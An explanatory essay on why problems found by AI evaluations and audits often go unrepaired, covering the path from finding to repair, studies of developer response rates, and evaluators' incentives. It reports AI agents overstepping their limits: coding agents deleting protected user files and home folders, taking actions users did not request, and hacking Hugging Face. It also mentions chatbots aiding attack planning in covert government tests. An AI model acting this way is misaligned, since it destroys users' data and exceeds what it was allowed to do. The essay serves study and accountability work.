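# Why problems found by AI evaluations and audits often go unrepaired

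## What has to happen between a finding and a repair?

Companies that build AI, government institutes, non-profit groups, university researchers and journalists all test AI models before and after release. They look for harmful answers, unequal treatment of different groups of people, weak defences against misuse and, now that models operate computers, accidental damage. These tests find many problems, but someone then has to change the system to fix them. The people who can do that mostly work for the company that built it, on a schedule the testers do not control.

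An accident that a programmer described in September 2026 illustrates the problems. He had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, to fix a collection of programs, working on copies and leaving the original files alone. (An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a terminal or a browser.) One job was to clear out an old test folder. It contained 614 "junctions", which are Windows entries that look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the disk. These pointed to his live files. The agent followed them and in under two minutes deleted 48,218 files that he had told it to keep. The account in TechRadar's *'I broke something'* rests on the programmer's word, since it comes from his own Reddit post.

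### Evaluation, audit and red teaming

Suppose a tester now fills a dummy disk with junctions, gives the agent the same instructions a hundred times and counts the deletions. That is an evaluation, a test or study that measures what an AI model or system does. If the agent wipes protected files in nine of the runs, the tester has a finding, which is one specific problem that an evaluation or audit reports. Anthropic could train the model to recognise junctions. That would be a repair, because it removes the cause of the problem. Anthropic could also stop the agent from deleting anything outside a chosen folder. That would be a mitigation, because the agent would still mistake pointers for folders but would do less damage. Running the test again after either change is a retest, and a good retest also checks whether the change has broken anything.

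Developers (the companies that build and release the models) make the same distinction between repair and mitigation. Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that when an edit failed, it sometimes deleted the file and rewrote it, which loses the file if the agent is interrupted halfway. In OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, the Codex team promised that within a week it would limit risky sequences of edits, and that future models would behave better. Mitigations often come first because a limit on what the agent may do can be released in days, while a change in the model has to wait for the next round of training.

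*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with the open or implied aim of accountability. The assessors must be separate from the team that engineered the system, but they may work for the same company. The target must be specific, such as a product, a model or a dataset, so a paper about fairness in the abstract does not qualify. Accountability means that the result should inform a judgement with consequences. For example, a university group that measures how often coding agents delete files has run an evaluation. That evaluation is an audit if the group names Claude Code as its target, tests whether it meets the expectation that protected files survive, and wants Anthropic to answer for the result.

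Even so, the process that Birhane and colleagues describe ends with the auditors communicating their results and campaigning on them, and doesn't cover what the developer does next. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, an older proposal by Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), nearly all of them then at Google, goes a little further. It divides an audit inside a company into scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. In the reflection stage, the auditors and engineers write a joint plan that ranks the risks and failed tests and sets out what the engineers can do about them. For an imaginary photo booth whose smile detector works badly for some groups, the plan might be to retrain the detector on more varied faces and let customers choose whether to use it. For an imaginary tool that screens families for child abuse, the company might cancel the project.

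Raji and colleagues include a repair plan in their five stages but no retest of the repaired system. They also saw that the plan needs decision makers who can carry it out, and that auditors who work for the same company as the engineers may gradually start protecting its reputation.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that many AI companies attack their systems but leave out much of the rest of the practice. They write that an organisation should track what its red team finds, rank the problems by risk, put mitigations in place and verify that the fixes do not introduce new problems. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". Critics of auditing have a similar worry about audit washing, the use of a weak audit to make a system look accountable.

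Majumdar and colleagues offer this as a principle from security practice, without data on how often organisations skip the loop. Whether it holds also depends on the purpose of the test. If a company cancels a release because of a red team's results, or a customer buys something else, the exercise has served its purpose without any repair. When a company tests a product to make it safer, however, the argument seems right, because a list of faults does not achieve that until someone acts on it.

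### The six steps

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a chain of states, with a probability for each transition. Somebody asks for an explanation, the responsible party responds, the two sides debate, a forum passes judgement and imposes a sanction, and the developer updates the AI. Kun says that discussions of accountability usually leave out the update. The path of a finding after its discovery can be similarly divided into six steps.

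| Step | Who acts | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report it to someone who can act | The tester or user who found the problem | The finding sits in a paper or forum thread that no engineer on the product reads |
| Accept it as a problem | The developer's staff, who try to reproduce it | They put it down to user error, or never reply |
| Assign it | A manager with control over people's time | The problem has no owner, or its owner has no authority to change the model |
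| Repair or mitigate it | Engineers and the people who train the model | Nobody knows a method, or the work loses out to the next release |
| Retest | Testers, preferably other people than those who made the change | The developer announces a fix that nobody has checked |
| Keep it repaired | Whoever builds the later versions | An update brings the fault back (a regression) and no test catches it |

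Outsiders can follow several of these steps in the case of OpenAI's Codex models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026) disclosed that the models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made while the agent was working. (A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release.) OpenAI had noticed the problem itself, so the report and the acceptance both happened within the company. Its engineers then changed the training. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the model earned a reward if it did not undo them. The engineers also added prompting that has the agent resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The training addresses the cause, while the prompting is closer to a mitigation. For the retest, OpenAI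 built a new evaluation of whether the model preserves a user's changes.

Five months later, OpenAI checked whether the repair had lasted by rerunning the evaluation on GPT-5.6. It had released earlier models with extra cautious prompting to protect users' data, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, scored slightly below its predecessor GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, and level with it on a measure that also requires the model to finish the task. On this evidence, the repair more or less held even without the extra prompting.

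The card came out on 9 July 2026. By 16 July, OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes the explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI. Most of the users had given the agent full access and were running it without a sandbox, a closed-off area that normally limits what an agent can access. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining HOME, the variable that holds the location of a user's personal folder, and deleted the personal folder by mistake.

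OpenAI accepted the problem rather than calling it user error, which is roughly what the Reddit commenters told the programmer who lost his 48,218 files. The Decoder reported that the company said such deletions should not happen even in unprotected mode, and that it planned to mitigate the problem by revising the documentation, steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. Accounts of the damage differ. OpenAI spoke of files, whereas the OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written explanation, also lists entire operational databases.

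Whether the old fault had come back depends on how one words the finding. OpenAI's evaluation measures whether a model overwrites the user's changes and data during a task, and a model could preserve all of them and still wipe a personal folder by mishandling a variable. The repair held if the finding was "undoes users' edits", but not if it was "destroys data that the user wanted to keep".

Earlier warnings of the broader kind included a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, in which one user wrote that Codex, running an older model, had gone outside the project folder it was supposed to tidy and deleted 700 GB. The claim is unverified. Outsiders cannot tell whether a thread like this reaches an engineer, who was assigned to a problem, or how much time that person had. A developer can complete all six steps without publishing anything, so the lack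 of a public record does not prove that a problem went unrepaired. The same caution applies to every published count of developers' responses.

### What the steps do to the odds

Suppose that each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others. The share of findings that end in a lasting repair is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If each step between a finding and a lasting repair succeeds 80% of the time, then of 100 findings, 80 reach someone who can act, 64 are accepted, 51 get an owner, 41 lead to a change, 33 pass a retest and 26 stay repaired. About three in four findings drop out, even though no step does especially badly. Perfecting one step, such as reporting, would raise the total only to 33. For half of all findings to stay repaired, every step would have to succeed about 89% of the time.

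These numbers are invented, and real steps are not independent. A finding that is alarming and clearly demonstrated tends to do better at every step than an obscure one. If half of all findings have a 95% chance of passing each step and the other half have a 65% chance, the average is still 80%, but about 41% of findings now end in a lasting repair. This is because the failures are concentrated in the same findings. The steps also don't always happen in order. In Kun's chain, a forum can reopen the debate before it reaches a judgement, and a request for an explanation can lead directly to an update. A new model may also lose an old fault by accident, even if nobody reported it.

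### When leaving a finding alone is the right decision

Some findings are wrong, because the test contains an error or the result is due to chance. For example, GPT-5.6 did slightly worse than its predecessors on some tests with images, but OpenAI judged the differences not statistically significant. Engineers who tried to fix such a result could easily damage a model that works. Other findings are correct but too minor to justify the effort. If 20 of every 100 reported findings are wrong or trivial, a developer that correctly judges every finding will accept only 80% of them.

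A developer can also accept a real risk for a good reason. Majumdar and colleagues insist on follow-through, but they also write that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies. I read their charge of performance as aimed at organisations with no process for deciding which risks to address, not at those that consider a risk and decide to accept it. OpenAI accepted a lower score for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model that scored 0.933 on a test of avoiding disallowed answers, against 0.967 for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The company called this acceptable because it did not expect anyone to deploy the model for conversation. Outsiders can check this kind of reason, and it would no longer hold if people started using the model for conversation.

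In OpenAI's own tests on coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, including by taking actions the user had not asked for. OpenAI released the model and noted that absolute rates remained low. A low rate is a decent argument for release when users can undo the damage, but a much weaker one when many people use an agent that can erase a personal folder. The Decoder connected the July deletions with the behaviour OpenAI had disclosed, but Sottiaux's account of a simple mistake with a variable makes that connection less certain.

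Raji and colleagues suggested that AI auditors could develop thresholds below which they would tolerate a risk, as safety engineers usually do, for instance for how far error rates may differ between groups of people. They conceded that this would be difficult. Such thresholds would be a partial safeguard against convenient acceptance. They work best if the company sets them before the results come in, because afterwards it will be tempted to set them just beyond whatever the test found.

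## How often does an AI evaluation lead to a documented response?

Any count of how often developers act on findings needs a threshold as well, to leave out the trivial ones. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler borrowed theirs from the companies. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), covers outside tests of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. To count as adverse, a finding had to concern an identifiable model or developer and point to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which test results call for which safeguards.)

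The study's abstract reports 1,120 distinct findings from 449 evaluation reports, which government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, and 179 of those met the study's preset criteria for significant risk. The study found a specific and proportionate public response from the company to 25 of the 179 (14%) and none to the other 154 (86.0%).

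The 86% is the share of the 179 serious findings with no published response, not of all 1,120 findings, most of which gave the developer nothing to fix. A company that has published no response may still have acted, so the figure doesn't show that companies ignored these findings.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 (19%) had some documented uptake in policy, but only one had documented binding action by a government. Nearly all of the 25 company responses must therefore have been voluntary.

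### What counts as a response

The paper defines a specific and proportionate response as a specific mitigation, such as a model change, a new safeguard or an access restriction, that the company documents publicly and with explicit attribution. Explicit attribution presumably means that the company has to connect the change to the finding. Mitigations include repairs.

The definition is strict, and developers may have handled the 154 findings that don't meet it in very different ways. In some cases the developer may have done nothing. In others it may have investigated and publicly explained why it disagreed, which involves no mitigation but may have been the right decision. It may also have fixed the problem without telling anyone, or announced a new safeguard without mentioning the evaluator whose work prompted it.

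A case made public on the same day as the study shows how hard it can be to tell these apart. GAO, which carries out audits for the US Congress, reported in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had given investigators information that could help someone plan an attack. The report came too late for the Belfer Center count, which stops in August. But the companies behind all four chatbots replied in writing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), so the definition can be tested on their replies.

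In a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, OpenAI wrote that "we continuously test our systems, identify gaps, and strengthen our safeguards". Any developer could write that at any time, so it should not count as a documented response. More concretely, OpenAI took the requests behind 325 of the responses that the auditors had reviewed and reran them on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The company reported that the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). This is closer to a retest than to a mitigation, and the auditors did not verify it independently.

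SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, wrote that it had improved every layer of its technology since the tests, including training and moderation. Google pointed out that the tests involved earlier models and that its safeguards were improving. Anthropic described protections it had added after the tests. These statements don't establish that the audit prompted the changes, since the companies would have been working on safeguards anyway. Depending on how strict they were, a coder might count between zero and three qualifying responses from the four companies, even though the chatbots were probably safer in November than in the spring.

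Anthropic also asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results. The auditors had left their prompts and techniques out of the report so that other people could not use them to repeat the experiments. This was a sensible precaution, but a developer that cannot reproduce a finding will struggle to accept that there is a problem, let alone fix it. Anthropic also objected that the tests covered a single point in time and had too few trials for statistical significance, and the auditors agreed.

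Even the auditors could not always tell whether a company had responded to their tests. Two of the companies removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and the auditors could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors.

### Unrepaired or undocumented?

The 25 documented responses give a floor for how often developers responded to the 179 findings. The true rate depends on how many of the other 154 they handled silently. If that share is *s*, the response rate is

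(25 + 154 × *s*) / 179.

| Share of the 154 handled silently | Findings with a response | Response rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25 | 14% |
| A quarter | about 64 | 35% |
| Half | 102 | 57% |
| Three quarters | about 141 | 78% |

If developers responded to half of the findings, they must have silently dealt with about 65 of the 154 that have no documented response. Nearly three in four of their 90 responses would then have left no public trace that met the definition. That share is high but not absurd, given how much the definition demands. A true rate of exactly 14% is harder to believe, because it would mean companies that keep retraining their models and updating their filters never fixed one of these problems without crediting the evaluator. The true rate is probably between 14% and 50%, and no published data narrow it down much further.

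Mistakes in the coding would matter less. If ten of the 154 findings turned out to have a qualifying response after all, the documented rate would rise from 14% to 20%. The rate may also be low partly because some developers had little time to respond. A developer that learned of a problem from a report in August 2026 had at most three and a half months before the study came out, and changing a model can take longer than that. The 14% is also an average over all the developers, so one company could be answering most findings and another none.

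The floor applies only to these 179 findings, not to everything that outside evaluators discover. Developers often invite evaluators to test a model before release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a developer decides whether to release a model. If the developer fixes a problem during this cycle, the evaluator may never publish it as a finding, in which case the count leaves out a problem that was fixed.

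Failures to act on findings can also go uncounted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses assessments by outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like that of its employees. Some of these arrangements could include an exit clause, which might persuade more developers to take part but would let them block publication of adverse findings. A developer that blocked a finding and then did nothing about it would not appear among the 154. So the response rate for all findings, published or not, could be higher or lower than the rate for the published ones.

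If silent repairs were rare, the share of findings that ended in a lasting repair could be well below 14%. A company that restricts access to a model has responded to the finding, but the model may behave just as before for everyone who still has access. A documented model change may also fail, or a later version may undo it, and the count does not require a retest.

### Why developers keep quiet

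Security is the most defensible reason for developers not to disclose their fixes. If a developer announces that its filters now catch a particular trick, readers learn that the trick used to work, and it may still work on an older version or on another company's model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly notes that detailed assessment reports are more likely than summaries to expose vulnerabilities, proprietary information or sensitive details of internal systems.

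Liability probably matters as well. A public statement that a company changed its model because it was dangerous could count against the company if someone who had used the earlier version sued. Writing up a fix also takes time that engineers could spend on the next one. And after retraining a model on thousands of new examples, a developer may not know which of them fixed an old problem, so it could not honestly attribute the change to any one finding.

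Even companies that report on outside tests often omit the details readers need to trace a response. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards frequently mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. Reporting also varies between developers and between audits of the same developer. If a system card does not name the evaluator or describe the finding, readers cannot match a new safeguard to that finding. The developer might have repaired the problem and still be counted as having given no response.

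This also makes trends hard to interpret. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, introduced a new edition of an index that rates how open AI companies are, and reported that the industry was withholding key information. Suppose that developers act on 40 of every 100 findings in two successive years, but document half of their actions in the first year and a quarter in the second. The documented response rate falls from 20% to 10%, even though developers acted on the same share of findings. A developer could also double its documented rate by writing better system cards, without fixing anything more.

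Security justifies keeping an attack's method secret, and keeping the problem itself secret until it is fixed. It is a weaker reason for never confirming that the company dealt with a finding. Attackers who learn of a fix can stop trying that approach, but they could usually learn as much by trying it once. Companies can also keep some information secret and still allow independent reporting. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, and all four let it publish without their approval. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the report still omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

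For people outside the company, an unannounced fix is not much better than an unfixed problem, because they have to behave as if the problem were still there. A programmer who runs Codex without a sandbox needs to know whether it might still wipe a personal folder. A business that has built a product on an older model has to decide whether moving to the new one is worthwhile. If developers announced their fixes, any other developers with the same weakness could copy them, and evaluators, whose time is limited, could concentrate on retesting the problems that a developer claims to have solved.

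When developers don't publish their responses, they also lose much of the reward for making repairs. Suppose one developer fixes 80 of 100 serious findings and another fixes none. If neither publishes anything, a customer or journalist can't tell them apart from the public record, and the first developer gets no credit for the engineering it paid for. This is why a low documented rate is a problem even if the true rate is respectable, and why the Belfer Center study looks to food, drugs, energy, transport and finance for formal ways of making companies respond.

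### After something has gone wrong

Xiao, Zou and colleagues, in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI failures and controversies that volunteers maintain. They used every complete entry received before December 2024. Developers might be expected to respond more often after a system has hurt someone than after an evaluation finds a problem, because victims, reporters and sometimes regulators are then asking questions.

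Three of the researchers read the incidents to see what had followed each one. From a sample of 200, they developed a list of ten kinds of action, grouped under four aims. They then had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, read the summaries and linked articles and mark which actions had occurred and who had taken them. Human coders labelled 200 incidents to check the model. Its labels were correct for 87% of the actions and 79% of the people or organisations behind them.

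| Aim | Share of incidents | Actions that count towards it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledgment | 54% | Statement by the responsible party (51%), public outcry (9%) |
| Attribution of responsibility | 47% | Investigation (34%), start of legal action (17%) |
| Remedy | 25% | Removal of content or product recall (11%), fines and other penalties (11%), compensation (6%) |
| Reform | 20% | Change to the AI's design or development (11%), change of law or policy (7%), withdrawal of a product or feature (4%) |

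The names of the aims can suggest more than a response achieved. Acknowledgment includes denials, such as when Tesla published vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. Remedy includes fines, which punish a company without changing its system. On the other hand, Air Canada's promise to update a chatbot that had misinformed a customer counts only as a statement, even though a repair may have followed. Figma, a design software company, reviewed an AI feature that it suspected of copying existing designs, but never fully disclosed what it found.

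Three of the ten actions resemble the responses that the Belfer Center study counts. AI companies made design changes after 109 incidents, removed or recalled something after 97, and withdrew a product or feature after 39. They took at least one of these three actions after 109 to 245 incidents (10% to 23%), depending on how often the actions overlapped. They issued statements after 489 incidents, about four and a half times as many as for design changes.

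The small percentages are uncertain. Only 47 incidents involved a withdrawal, so if the model mislabeled a few dozen incidents, the true count could be double or half that. The definition of a response matters even more. When the researchers selected incidents for their sample, they looked for tangible outcomes, including refunds, redesigns, staffing changes and investigations with consequences. By this standard, 671 of the 1,060 incidents (63%) had a substantial response, compared with 4% that involved a withdrawal. Quoting only one of these figures could make the industry look either responsive or unresponsive.

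The repository draws mainly on news articles and other public sources, which biases the rates in two directions. It overrepresents high-profile cases, which inflates the rates because companies have more reason to act on publicized failures. But reporters seldom hear about changes inside a company, so the data would miss a quiet repair, even after a famous incident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

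The 10% to 23% and the 14% do not show that developers respond to harm about as often as they respond to evaluations, because the two studies cover different populations. An evaluation finding concerns something that a model did in a test, and often nobody has yet been harmed by it. An incident has usually affected someone, but the AI's developer may not be at fault. For example, Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police for using Clearview AI's facial recognition system without proper authorisation, a problem that a software change would not have fixed. Many of the incidents also involved face filters, driving systems or hiring tools, whereas the evaluations concerned frontier models.

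The similarity is therefore weak evidence about the rates. But both studies suggest that outsiders can see companies changing their systems in only a minority of cases. After incidents, outsiders see companies talk much more often than they see them make changes.

### When there is nothing to follow

Both counts start from published problems, but the developers of many AI agents publish no safety test results. The AI Agent Index, an annual survey led by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge, covers 30 prominent agents and draws on public information and correspondence with developers up to the end of 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (February 2026), 25 of the 30 disclose no internal safety results and 23 provide no data from third-party tests, so at least 18 (25 + 23 − 30) provide neither.

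The developers may still have run tests and repaired what they found, but without published results from before a repair, outsiders have nothing to compare with an agent's later behaviour. Security incidents or concerns are public for only five of the agents. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of an agent, is documented in two. If a researcher finds this vulnerability in one of the others, they may have no way to tell whether the developer already knew.

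Only four of the agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Outsiders could follow the history of Codex's destructive edits only because OpenAI had published so much about that agent. A similar problem in a typical browser agent, which operates a web browser for the user, would have been much harder to follow. The survey found no public information for 64% of the safety-related fields for browser agents, compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents also act with the least supervision, so an unrepaired fault could lead to a wrong purchase or a leaked password before the user notices.

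Many developers publish safety information about the language model underlying an agent but little about the agent itself. Staufer argues that this leaves out behaviour that arises from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies. The deletions by GPT-5.6 support this argument, because the damage depended on what the agent had permission to access as well as on the model's mistake. Repairing the model might make such mistakes rarer in every product that uses it, while fixing one agent's permissions would protect only that agent's users.

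Outside China, almost all the agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini. A small company's agent may therefore improve or get worse because OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has changed the underlying model. If an evaluator reports a fault to the company and the fault later disappears, the company may have repaired it, or a model update may have removed it without the company doing anything.

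## What are evaluators rewarded for?

Few evaluators have much reason to retest a system after its developer has changed it. They depend on publications, grants, fees or public money, and they get most of these for producing the report, whatever the developer does next.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 by outside organisations, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to test. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would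 predict.

The paper could map only what evaluators and funders disclose, and a system card covers only the tests that the developer chose to mention. A newspaper that tests a chatbot without asking the developer probably won't appear. The results therefore describe the evaluators that developers work with, who are also the ones best placed to talk to the engineers. The field is so small that an evaluator working with three developers loses a third of its partners if it falls out with one.

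What an evaluator stands to gain or lose depends on who pays it, roughly as follows.

| Evaluator | Gain from a report | Gain from pressing for a repair | Risk in pressing for a repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers | A publication and citations | Sometimes a name for having changed a product | Months without a new paper |
| Non-profit evaluators | Standing with donors, invitations to test the next model | Proof for donors that the work makes a difference | Access to unreleased models |
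| Commercial auditors | A fee | A follow-up contract, if the client wants one | The client |
| Government institutes | Information for ministers | Safer products for the public | Developers' voluntary cooperation |
| Journalists and campaigners | Readers, members, donations | A second story or a won campaign | Fairly little, since few of them rely on the developer for access |

### Publications, stories and fees

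Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, law firms, consultancies and governments. Among the academic audits of products, models and algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned some form of "bias" but only 14% mentioned "accountability". Counting words in abstracts is a crude measure, but on closer reading they also found that academics rarely presented their findings with demands for specific changes. They attribute this to academic norms, under which the aim of an audit is a publication.

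Those norms also discourage retests. Suppose a researcher shows that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to one group of patients, and the developer then retrains the model. A second test showing that the gap had closed would help patients and the developer. But a journal's reviewers might see an old method, an old question and no effect. In the six months the retest took, the researcher could have found a new fault in another model.

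Journalists had the most impact of all the groups in the review. Investigations by ProPublica and The Markup led to changes, including the end of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that had favoured rich, urban patients. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against welfare cuts that an algorithm had determined for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. Both groups have a reason to return to a case. Journalists can publish another story if the company has changed nothing, and campaign groups exist to win changes.

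The comparison favors journalists and campaign groups, though, because Birhane and colleagues looked at two of the most prominent outlets and six prominent campaign groups, but at hundreds of academic papers, most of which few people will have read. The average newspaper test of a chatbot may achieve no more than the average academic paper. Academic audits brought the most visible changes when the auditors publicly called out a company and when reporters, activists or regulators took up the results. This suggests an academic finding can lead to as much change as a journalist's if somebody campaigns on it, but universities seldom reward campaigning.

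Commercial auditors can do follow-up work if a client pays for it, but the client also decides how far they go. A consultancy that pushes harder than its client wants may lose the next contract to a less demanding competitor. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and set its scope. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a campaign group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Critics accused the company of misrepresenting what ORCAA had found.

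Larger firms can have more at stake than the audit fee. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to NPR, Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. Some organisations disclose such conflicts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, promises to disclose sponsorship and data access agreements, and aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would. Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but it doesn't remove the evaluator's financial incentive.

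### Access as payment

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it says on its website that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, the units developers use to measure use of their models. NPR reported METR's disclosure that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees.

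Access also helps evaluators raise money from donors. METR (2025) wrote in a progress report that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, and described a plan to assess risks periodically in partnership with AI companies. The following June, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) highlighted its "unprecedented access" to the companies' internal models and information. Donors have good reason to value such access, because nobody can assess an unreleased model from outside. But this means a developer can withdraw access that an evaluator needs for both research and fundraising.

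The best evidence that relying on developers for access affects what evaluators write comes from evaluators themselves. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and OpenAI let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in October, reports that the two groups edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Evaluators have little to gain from this admission, so it is credible. It shows that concern about access affects wording and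 emphasis, but not that anyone suppressed a finding.

Having access does not stop evaluators from criticising a developer, either. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. The original version of the review concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic still gave METR sensitive internal data for another assessment that autumn. However, METR is probably the best-known evaluator in the field, and shutting it out would have made news. A small university group might not get a second invitation. METR was also criticising an argument, which Anthropic could improve by writing a better report. That would cost a company far less than retraining a model before launch.

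### Scope, time and publication

Most outside testing happens because a developer agrees to it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework a score of 25% for its commitment to having third parties replicate evaluations. OpenAI had promised to work with outside testers only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Evaluators have more freedom within an agreed area. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods.

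The developer's choice of which area to test still affects repairs. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. If a developer asks a team to test a new model's knowledge of biology, the team has no mandate to check whether last year's fault in the coding agent has come back. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that most third-party evaluations have had no access to companies' internal systems, so few outsiders could check those systems anyway.

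Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before release, but got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of outside evaluations, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

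SecureBio had six calendar days, less than the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) allows for its lightest tier of testing. That tier is automated and takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In the most thorough tier, the tests alone can take several weeks.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model shortly before launch. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and has an interest in deeper access, but the timing is a problem regardless. If evaluators find a serious problem a week before launch, engineers have time to add a filter but not to retrain the model, so late testing favours mitigations even if both groups would prefer a repair.

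Publication became the most contentious of these terms in autumn 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies said they were worried that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

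Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it asked only for confidential information to be redacted, not for approval of the full text, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's right to approve new evaluators' reports matters most here, because new evaluators have the least bargaining power and the most to gain from a second contract.

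A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic did not control METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, which METR could share freely, but it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

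McCandlish's reason is plausible for this subject, because explaining what speeds up AI research comes close to explaining how to speed it up. Other assessments may not need such extensive redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Amodei has promised that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, remains wary. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

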